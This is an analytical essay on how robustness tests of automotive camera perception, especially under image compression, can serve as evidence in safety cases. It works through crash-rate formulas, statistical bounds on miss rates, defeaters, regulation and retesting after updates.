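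Hawkins presents the table as simplified, and it has no row for compression or image style. Judging by the requirements Hawkins restates, though, developers can address both at several points under ISO/PAS 8800. They must define the component's input space, including image format and resolution as well as the road environment. They must also assess differences between the development system and the one in the vehicle, give every test a pass or fail criterion, and report any part of the input space where the component doesn't meet its requirements. If a car compresses its camera images, compression strength belongs in that input space. Adding four levels of it to the table would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 6,912.

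The images must also be representative of the vehicle's own camera under the data requirements. The example meets this requirement with images from a different camera in Germany, on the grounds that the camera has comparable performance and identical resolution. Two cameras with comparable performance and identical resolution could still compress their images very differently.

Hawkins tests fog in the most detail, aiming to show that the component spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen model keeps its mAP at 0.90 or above up to an artificial haze strength of 0.5. But the guide doesn't convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres or report how well people did on the same images, so the result doesn't yet support the comparison with a driver. Agnihotri and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between artificial and real fog, which is another reason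 for caution. Hawkins suggests that if the model fails in denser fog, developers could restrict the system to fog up to a certain level. A developer could limit compression in the same way, and have the car slow down or stop when compression on its camera link exceeds the limit.

### Linking missed frames to crashes

The template of Salay and colleagues, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), turns the derivation into a calculation. For each type of hazard, it estimates an upper limit for

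crash rate = exposure × pattern rate × crash probability

Exposure is how often the dangerous situation arises. The pattern rate is the probability that the component then makes a dangerous series of errors, and the last factor is the probability that this series ends in a crash. Since conditions such as rain or darkness make errors more likely, the template calculates the pattern rate separately for each condition and weights it by how common the condition is:

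pattern rate = Σⱼ P(pattern | condition j) × P(condition j)

Compression strength could be one of these conditions. Its probability should be estimated for the dangerous situation, not for driving in general, because compression varies with the scene. A crowded junction contains more detail than an empty road, so at a fixed data rate the encoder has to compress it more strongly.

Salay and colleagues tried the template on a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A tracker remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. In the worst case, a further 0.48 seconds without braking, or five frames, makes a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the pattern rate is

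P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The researchers measured p on real driving data and added a margin for sampling error.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with 99% margin | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
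| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The pattern rate is about 1 × 10⁻⁴ when weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of it, although they make up less than 5% of the data and the detector missed fewer cars in them. Their share is this high because having only 67 crowded frames requires a large margin. Without that margin, the measured 4.5% would give a probability of about 10⁻⁷ for crowded scenes. Testing more crowded frames could therefore strengthen the safety case considerably without changing the detector.

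The researchers assumed that there was one stopped car every 500 metres and that every dangerous pattern led to a crash. They estimated 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or about one every 5,000 kilometres. This is an upper estimate for a single hazard, and far too high for a real car.

Under the same formula, a modest loss of accuracy can matter a great deal. If compression doubled the miss rate in normal scenes from 6.7% to 13.4%, the probability of 14 or more misses would rise roughly a thousandfold, from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻². This calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it, and for such cars the formula would greatly underestimate the danger.

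### The 2025 camera example

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied ISCaP to a camera detector, YOLOv5x6, and the same hazard of a stopped car ahead. They described images from BDD100K by weather, scene and time of day, and by properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. A learned monitor sorted these conditions into ten groups. They excluded two groups in which the monitor predicted unreliable detection and calculated the crash rate for the other eight.

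| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of hazardous misses | 0.23185 | Share of images with a hazardous miss, weighted by group |
| Exposure | 0.0022 | One stopped car every 500 metres, at 40 km/h and 10 frames per second |
| Crash probability | 1 | Assumption that every hazardous miss causes a crash |
| Crash rate | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Product of the three |

Salvi and colleagues give their result, 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, without a unit, but it is a rate per frame because the exposure is per frame. At 40 km/h, the car travels 1.11 metres between frames, so with one stopped car every 500 metres, the exposure is 1.11 / 500 = 0.0022. At 36,000 frames an hour, the result would mean about 18 crashes an hour, or nearly one for every four stopped cars.

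Part of the explanation seems to be that the paper skips a step. It describes the tracker and the 14 misses, but its calculation uses the miss rate for single frames as the rate for the whole pattern. Including the step would not lower the result. At a miss rate of 23%, the formula for 55 frames gives about a 40% probability of 14 or more misses, so the single-frame rate isn't a cautious substitute.

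The 23% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In a separate test on validation images from the permitted conditions, hazardous misses affected only about 0.5% of images, while misses of any kind affected roughly 40%. Using 0.5% would lower the calculated crash rate to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per frame before accounting for the tracker. The monitor also caught none of the hazardous misses in that test, though it rarely interrupted the system without need. Salvi and colleagues leave the final judgement to a safety expert, who would need an explanation of these differences before relying on the result.

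The example is still a useful model for image-quality tests. Its conditions already include blur and contrast, and a developer could add compression strength in the same way. The calculation would then show how much each compression level contributes to the crash rate, provided the miss rates come from sequences encoded the same way as in the car.

### Regulation in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment. They must also demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails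 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), they must do this with structured evidence, which is close to a safety case.

Neither report mentions a test of image style or compression. The duties they describe apply to the driving system as a whole, so such a test would normally be part of the manufacturer's own evidence. The adopted text, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, is the authority on the detailed provisions, and Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) links to it.

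Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, but an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may refer to different legal instruments, since UNECE administers separate agreements for regulations tied to type approval and for global technical regulations.

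In the EU, automated vehicles need type approval before manufacturers can sell them. Loba and colleagues note that international regulation already makes a safety argument a condition of type approval. Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, most duties for high-risk AI don't apply directly to products covered by the vehicle type-approval laws. Instead, the Act amends those laws so that the European Commission must take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. These requirements cover accuracy and robustness only in general terms and don't name a style or compression test.

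China helped draft the UN rules, and its industry ministry is speeding up work on mandatory national standards, according to *КМГ*, a Bulgarian news report from 24 Chasa. The standards will build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements. They will cover level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which can operate without one inside their ODD. The report mentions no style or compression test, so a manufacturer would have to judge from its own camera system whether its safety case needs one.

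## Whether robustness results should count as assurance evidence

If a segmentation network loses little accuracy on compressed images, its developer's boldest option is to cite that result as direct evidence that the vehicle is safe around pedestrians. Xie and colleagues reasoned roughly this way in 2021, when they inferred from SegFormer's scores on corrupted images that it suited safety-critical applications. A more modest option is to support a narrower claim, such as that the network was a sensible choice or that it tolerates JPEG compression at a stated quality. The developer could also leave the result out of the safety case and use it only as a research diagnostic.

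Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) come closest to the modest use. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, they concluded that existing evaluation methods provided "evidence of only limited value" for a safety case, but that a combination of them might be convincing. It is harder to find anyone who argues for leaving such results out. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) wrote in *Eliminative Induction* that a successful test result is "by itself, meaningless", but they meant that it needs an explanation of which reason for doubt it removes.

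### From a score to a claim

Burton and colleagues wrote down what a developer assumes when citing a test score. In simplified notation, it is

E(s) > T ⇒ P(G) > C

Here s is the set of test images, E(s) is the score on them, and T is the pass mark. G is a safety guarantee, such as detecting a pedestrian on a crossing, and P(G) is the probability that the component meets it on inputs within the stated conditions. C is the probability the vehicle needs. A test report establishes only that E(s) reaches T, so the developer has to justify separately the inference that P(G) reaches C.

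According to Burton and colleagues, using robustness results as assurance evidence requires four further claims. The test images must be able to expose the faults that matter, and they must represent the conditions of use. The score must be demonstrably related to real performance. The results must also hold for untested inputs, even when a failure has a cause nobody has thought of.

In one test of a detector meant to find partly hidden pedestrians, researchers trained SqueezeNet, a small CNN, on labelled street images and then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images. Ten of the network's internal channels had responded to the lower body in about 80% to 85% of cases, but with the mask they responded in only 5% to 25%. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this sensitivity to legs.

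The experiment gives the developer a reason to test whether the detector finds people standing behind prams or street furniture. It doesn't show that the detector fails when legs are hidden. Burton and colleagues had picked those channels for their response to the lower body, and in their example image the detector still found a woman whose legs they had masked.

### Reasons for doubt

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a condition under which the conclusion could be wrong even though the evidence is sound.

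If the campus shuttle's detector missed a recorded pedestrian only after JPEG compression, that would be a rebutting defeater for the claim that the detector copes with such compression. Finding that the tests had used a different JPEG encoder would undermine the evidence. If the tests were correct but only ten volunteers had walked across the crossing, that would undercut the inference from those volunteers to pedestrians in general.

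Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many doubts the developer has eliminated. In their example of a medical device's keypad, they eliminate four of six doubts and write the result as 4|6, which is a count rather than a probability. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, apply a stricter rule. An unresolved doubt, or defeater, leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough.

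The strict rule seems better suited to pedestrian detection. Counting doubts gives one about the encoder the same weight as one about a typing error in the test log, and the total changes if someone splits one doubt into two. Goodenough and colleagues themselves pay more attention to which doubts remain than to how many there were. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts found in published safety cases and could help a developer look for ones they have overlooked.

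### A worked example

Suppose the shuttle's camera sends every frame to the computer as a separate JPEG, at a quality between 60 and 90 depending on how busy the link is. In the developer's tests, the network's mIoU on Cityscapes falls from 76.0 to 74.7 at quality 60. The developer wants to show that the shuttle misses at most one in 1,000 pedestrians at the crossings on its route. Based on the earlier braking calculation, a pedestrian counts as missed if the detector fails to find them in nine consecutive frames within 11.7 metres. The test results in this example are invented.

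The mIoU, averaged over 19 classes, fell by 1.3 points, so the class scores fell by 19 × 1.3 = 24.7 points in total. The IoU for people could have dropped from 80 to about 55 while every other class stayed the same, and the developer could still report that the network kept 98% of its mIoU.

Suppose the IoU for people fell by four points. The network could be drawing slightly ragged outlines around everyone or missing a few people completely, so the developer has to count people instead of pixels. They count a person as found if the network correctly labels at least half of that person's visible pixels, then sort the people by their visible height in the image.

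| Visible height | People in the test | Missed without compression | Missed at quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 pixels | 1,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 to 80 pixels | 1,000 | 20 | 32 |
| Under 40 pixels | 1,000 | 150 | 290 |

The overall miss rate rises from 5.8% to 10.9%, but how much this matters depends on the vehicle. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera shows a person H metres tall at a distance of d metres with a height of

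h = 1,000 × H / d

pixels. An adult of 1.7 metres is 145 pixels high at 11.7 metres, so for the shuttle the top row matters most, and there compression added only one miss. A vehicle with the same brakes travelling at 80 km/h would have to start braking 127 metres away, where the same adult is 13 pixels high. The bottom row would rule out this detector for that vehicle. Even for the shuttle, a one-metre-tall child whose lower half is behind a parked car has a visible height of only 43 pixels, which falls in the middle row.

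A developer therefore needs to link the test to a hazard before judging the result. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2025), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, trace how weaknesses in perception networks can cause accidents. They say poor generalisation can leave objects undetected in unfamiliar conditions and lead to a fatal collision. The hazard they link to poor robustness concerns images that an attacker has manipulated. Ordinary compression fits the generalisation hazard better, although machine-learning papers usually call it a robustness problem. The safety goal they set for generalisation is reliable detection in diverse and unseen scenarios. It contains no number, so the developer still has to derive one from the vehicle's braking distance and route.

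The Cityscapes images are also a problem because, as Burton and colleagues warn, lenses, image filters and buffering can differ between the system used for training and the one in the vehicle. Quality 60 in the test software may also differ from quality 60 in the shuttle's encoder. To remove these doubts, the developer records uncompressed video on the route with the shuttle's own camera and passes it through the shuttle's own encoder. Software that rates picture quality can't replace this step. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) points out that perceptual quality is not the same as reliable perception.

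The test should cover quality settings from 60 to 90 and continue below 60 until the detector fails. If misses increase sharply at quality 55, a slightly busier link could cause an accident, whereas a sharp increase at quality 20 would leave a comfortable margin. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of real driving clips with artificial degradations at several strengths, could help with an early search for such limits, but the final figures should come from the shuttle's own camera and encoder.

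### How many encounters are enough

Still images can't show whether the detector misses someone for nine frames in a row, so the developer needs video of complete encounters. Each encounter produces a single result, either missed or not missed. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit after 3,000 encounters without a miss is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%:

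(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

Zero misses in 3,000 independent encounters therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the miss rate. A single miss would raise the bound to about 0.16%. A test that allows one miss would need about 4,700 encounters to establish the same 0.1% bound.

This is enough to support the developer's claim, but the claim may be too weak. A shuttle that meets 200 pedestrians a day and fails to detect 0.1% of them would miss one about every five days. Showing a miss rate below one in a million the same way would take about three million encounters.

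Video frames are much easier to collect than footage of separate pedestrians, but they are not independent samples. At 10 frames per second, a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames, so 3,000 frames might show only 60 people. Successive frames contain the same clothes, background and light, and a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next. Video codecs that predict one frame from another add to this dependence.

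Statisticians often estimate the effective number of independent results with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 118 independent results. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 60, and a clean record bounds the miss rate at 4.9% instead of 0.1%.

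Whole encounters can also depend on one another. If ten volunteers each cross the road 300 times, the results provide little evidence about someone in a wheelchair. Compressing those 3,000 encounters at five quality settings produces 15,000 results from the same ten people.

Reusing encounters is an advantage, however, when the developer only wants to measure the effect of compression. The person, light and movement are identical with and without compression, so compression must have caused any additional misses. Suppose the detector detects the person in 3,000 independent encounters without compression and still does so in all of them at quality 60. The developer can claim with 95% confidence that compression at this setting causes a miss in no more than about 0.1% of such encounters. A robustness test can support this narrower claim well even if the detector's overall miss rate is unacceptable.

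A clean test result is much weaker evidence if the developer also used it to choose the network. Suppose 20 candidate networks all have a true miss rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of missing nothing in 3,000 encounters, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one misses nothing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer picks that network and cites its record, the record may be due only to luck. Testing the chosen network on new encounters removes this doubt. New encounters are also necessary if the developer trained the network on compressed versions of the old ones.

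### Covering different situations

A miss rate averaged over all encounters can hide a high miss rate in a dangerous situation, just as mIoU can hide poor performance on one class. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show this with a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K. They measured recall, the share of labelled people the detector found, and broke the results down by weather and time of day.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
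|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With r people found and s missed, their estimates come to

recall = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The recall estimate starts at 0.5 and becomes less uncertain as data accumulate. Combining the estimates for separate situations gave the same average recall as pooling all the results, but about 21 times as much uncertainty, because pooling does not account for how little data some situations have.

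Herd and colleagues give fog at dawn or dusk as an example of a situation where recall appears adequate but needs more testing. This is hard to accept when the detector found 5 of 22 people. If the 22 results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall figure. More testing is necessary, but the data already suggest a serious weakness. The main reason for caution is that several of the 22 people may have been in the same image, in which case the results would not be independent.

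The method also depends on how finely the developer divides the situations. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that misses may cluster in conditions their categories don't separate, such as dark clothing at night. They also count every miss equally, even when the person was far away or mostly hidden.

Situation coverage is a systematic way to choose the categories. Engineers list the factors that could affect the system, divide each into a few states and check which combinations their requirements or tests include. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to camera degradation and propose writing each requirement together with the conditions in which it must hold. For example, the component must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing 50 metres away under a specified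 combination of lens scratches, obstructions and other camera faults.

Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the factors into five groups and, after removing impossible combinations, count 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations within the groups. Combining all five groups would produce about 81 million. They leave deciding which combinations to prioritize to future work, and they propose the method without testing it.

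Their list includes image signal processing but not compression. It also leaves out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because they don't change image content. But dropped frames would matter a great deal for the shuttle, because if the link lost every second frame, the detector would have half as many frames in which to find a pedestrian before the shuttle must brake.

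Including a combination in a test is also much easier than showing that the detector is reliable in it. One image per combination would cover a grid of 12 situations, but showing that the miss rate is at most 0.1% in each would take 36,000 encounters in total without a miss. The developer could reduce this number by restricting the ODD or by concentrating on situations that are both common and difficult for the detector.

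### Whether failing tells more than passing

One counterexample can refute a claim that many successes can't prove, so a failure seems more informative than a pass. For a robustness test, that depends on how often safe and unsafe components would fail it. The following rates are invented.

| Test | Unsafe components that fail | Safe components that fail | Strength of a failure | Strength of a pass |
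|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score under moderate compression | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 for unsafe | 1.4 to 1 for safe |
| Missed pedestrians under extreme compression | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 for unsafe | 8 to 1 for safe |

The strength of a failure as evidence is the share of unsafe components that fail divided by the share of safe ones that fail. The strength of a pass is the share of safe components that pass divided by the share of unsafe ones that pass. In the first test, 98% of safe components and 70% of unsafe ones pass, so the strength of a pass is 98 / 70 = 1.4.

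Typical benchmark scores probably resemble the first test. A network can miss many pedestrians with little effect on its mIoU, so unsafe networks often pass. A network that fails such an easy test probably has a serious problem. In the second test, most safe detectors would also fail at JPEG quality 7, so failing it is a weak reason to reject a detector for a shuttle whose images never go below quality 60.

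Whether a failure refutes a claim also depends on what the claim says. A single missed pedestrian disproves the claim that the detector never misses anyone, but is compatible with a miss rate of one in 1,000. The failure may also occur outside the stated conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a severe perception failure under a combination of extreme conditions and occlusion by a tree, and interprets it as operation far outside the ODD. This can be a legitimate answer if the developer defined the ODD before the test and the vehicle can recognise when it has left the ODD. Otherwise, a developer could explain away any failure by redefining the ODD to exclude it.

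Developers can't keep diagnostics out of a safety case altogether, mainly because of failures. Bloomfield and colleagues count test failures as evidence against the claim the test was meant to support. If a research test shows that compression makes a perception system miss children, developers have to address that in the safety case, whatever the purpose of the test was. A good result on the same test may not belong in the argument. A high shape-bias score, for instance, doesn't obviously remove any doubt about missed pedestrians, because researchers still disagree about what the score measures.

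### An architecture's reputation

SegFormer's published results under many kinds of corruption are a reason to consider it for a shuttle, but not a reason to test it less. In Burton and colleagues' structure for a safety case, a developer can use these results to help justify the choice of model. The developer must also justify the training process and separately establish confidence in the test data and the performance evidence, which SegFormer's reputation can't provide.

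The diffusion experiment on Cityscapes showed that training can affect a network's behaviour as much as its architecture does. The deployed network may also have different weights, lower numerical precision or another decoder from the version its reputation is based on. The developer therefore needs to test the exact version that will run in the vehicle.

A network family's reputation can still help with planning those tests. If the family has a known weakness, such as SETR's poor results when only fine detail remains, the developer can test for it first. Skipping a test because the family usually passes would be unwise, since the test is meant to show whether this network is an exception.

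### Combining several kinds of evidence

No single piece of evidence has to prove on its own that a vehicle is safe, so it may seem unfair to criticise a JPEG robustness result for failing to do so. Burton and colleagues' formula can include several measures, each with its own pass mark, which together have to justify the claim.

This is a good reply if the different pieces of evidence remove different doubts. The shuttle's developer could combine braking tests, recall by distance, complete encounters from the route and a check that the vehicle slows down when image quality drops. Ten mIoU results for ten different corruptions would be a much weaker combination, and adding more would not help, because none would show how many pedestrians the detector missed or for how long. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that under UL 4600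 an argument is valid only if evidence supports all its claims and the evidence is itself valid, so a large amount of evidence can't make up for an unsupported claim.

Other sensors can reduce how much the developer has to prove about the camera. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 0.1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in one of a million encounters. Image compression doesn't affect lidar, so lidar is a good safeguard against camera misses caused by compression. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is hidden from both sensors until it is too late, the combined miss rate is at least 100 times higher than it would be if the misses were independent. The developer therefore has to measure how often both sensors fail together.

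### Evidence from simulation

Some encounters, such as a child running out in front of the shuttle, are too dangerous to stage. The developer can simulate them, but then has to show that the results apply to the real vehicle. Compression makes this harder. Real camera images contain noise and irregular surfaces that take a lot of data to encode, and rendered images may contain less of both. At the same data rate, the encoder could then compress the rendered images more gently, and the detector would do better in the simulator than on the road.

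One way to check a simulator is to recreate real encounters in it and compare which pedestrians the detector misses in simulation and in reality. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work that tested a simulator by correlating its results with real ones. A high correlation is useful but not enough here, because it could occur even if every simulated miss rate were ten times too low.

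To speed up simulation in CARLA, Sadeghi and colleagues replaced a vehicle's lidar detector with a small network that predicts, from details such as an object's position, size and occlusion, whether the detector would find it. This reduced the computing time by a factor of 20, and the simulated vehicle behaved much as it did with the real detector. However, the substitute cannot produce false detections, so tests with it cannot reveal whether the vehicle would brake for objects that don't exist. A similar substitute for a camera detector would also miss the effects of compression unless its developers trained it on the detector's results for compressed images and gave it the compression strength as an input.

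### Retesting after an update

A new model or codec can bring back doubts that earlier tests had removed. In Goodenough and colleagues' keypad example, one doubt was that the reviewers might not have examined the current design. The same doubt applies to a shuttle that receives a software update the week after its tests. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cover changes over time in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems.

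Developers need good records to know which doubts have returned. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that developers often document defeaters inconsistently. It proposes a standard card for each defeater that records, among other things, the system version, the operating conditions, the remaining risk and the events that should trigger a new review. For the doubt about JPEG compression, these events would include a new encoder, new camera firmware, retrained or quantised weights, and a lower minimum quality on the camera link.

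If only the encoder changes, the developer can pass the original uncompressed recordings through the new encoder and run the detector again, without repeating any drives. This is a good reason to keep those recordings, despite the storage they require. If engineers trained a new model on encounters that the old one missed, a result with no misses on those encounters is no longer independent evidence, and they need new encounters to test it. With any new model, they also cannot simply add its results to the old model's. Herd and colleagues warn that their method never discounts old observations, so it can become overconfident when performance changes.

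It is still worth running the old and new models on the same encounters and examining every pedestrian that only the new model misses. Each model might miss three people in 3,000, but if the three missed only by the new model are all children, the update has made the shuttle more dangerous for children.
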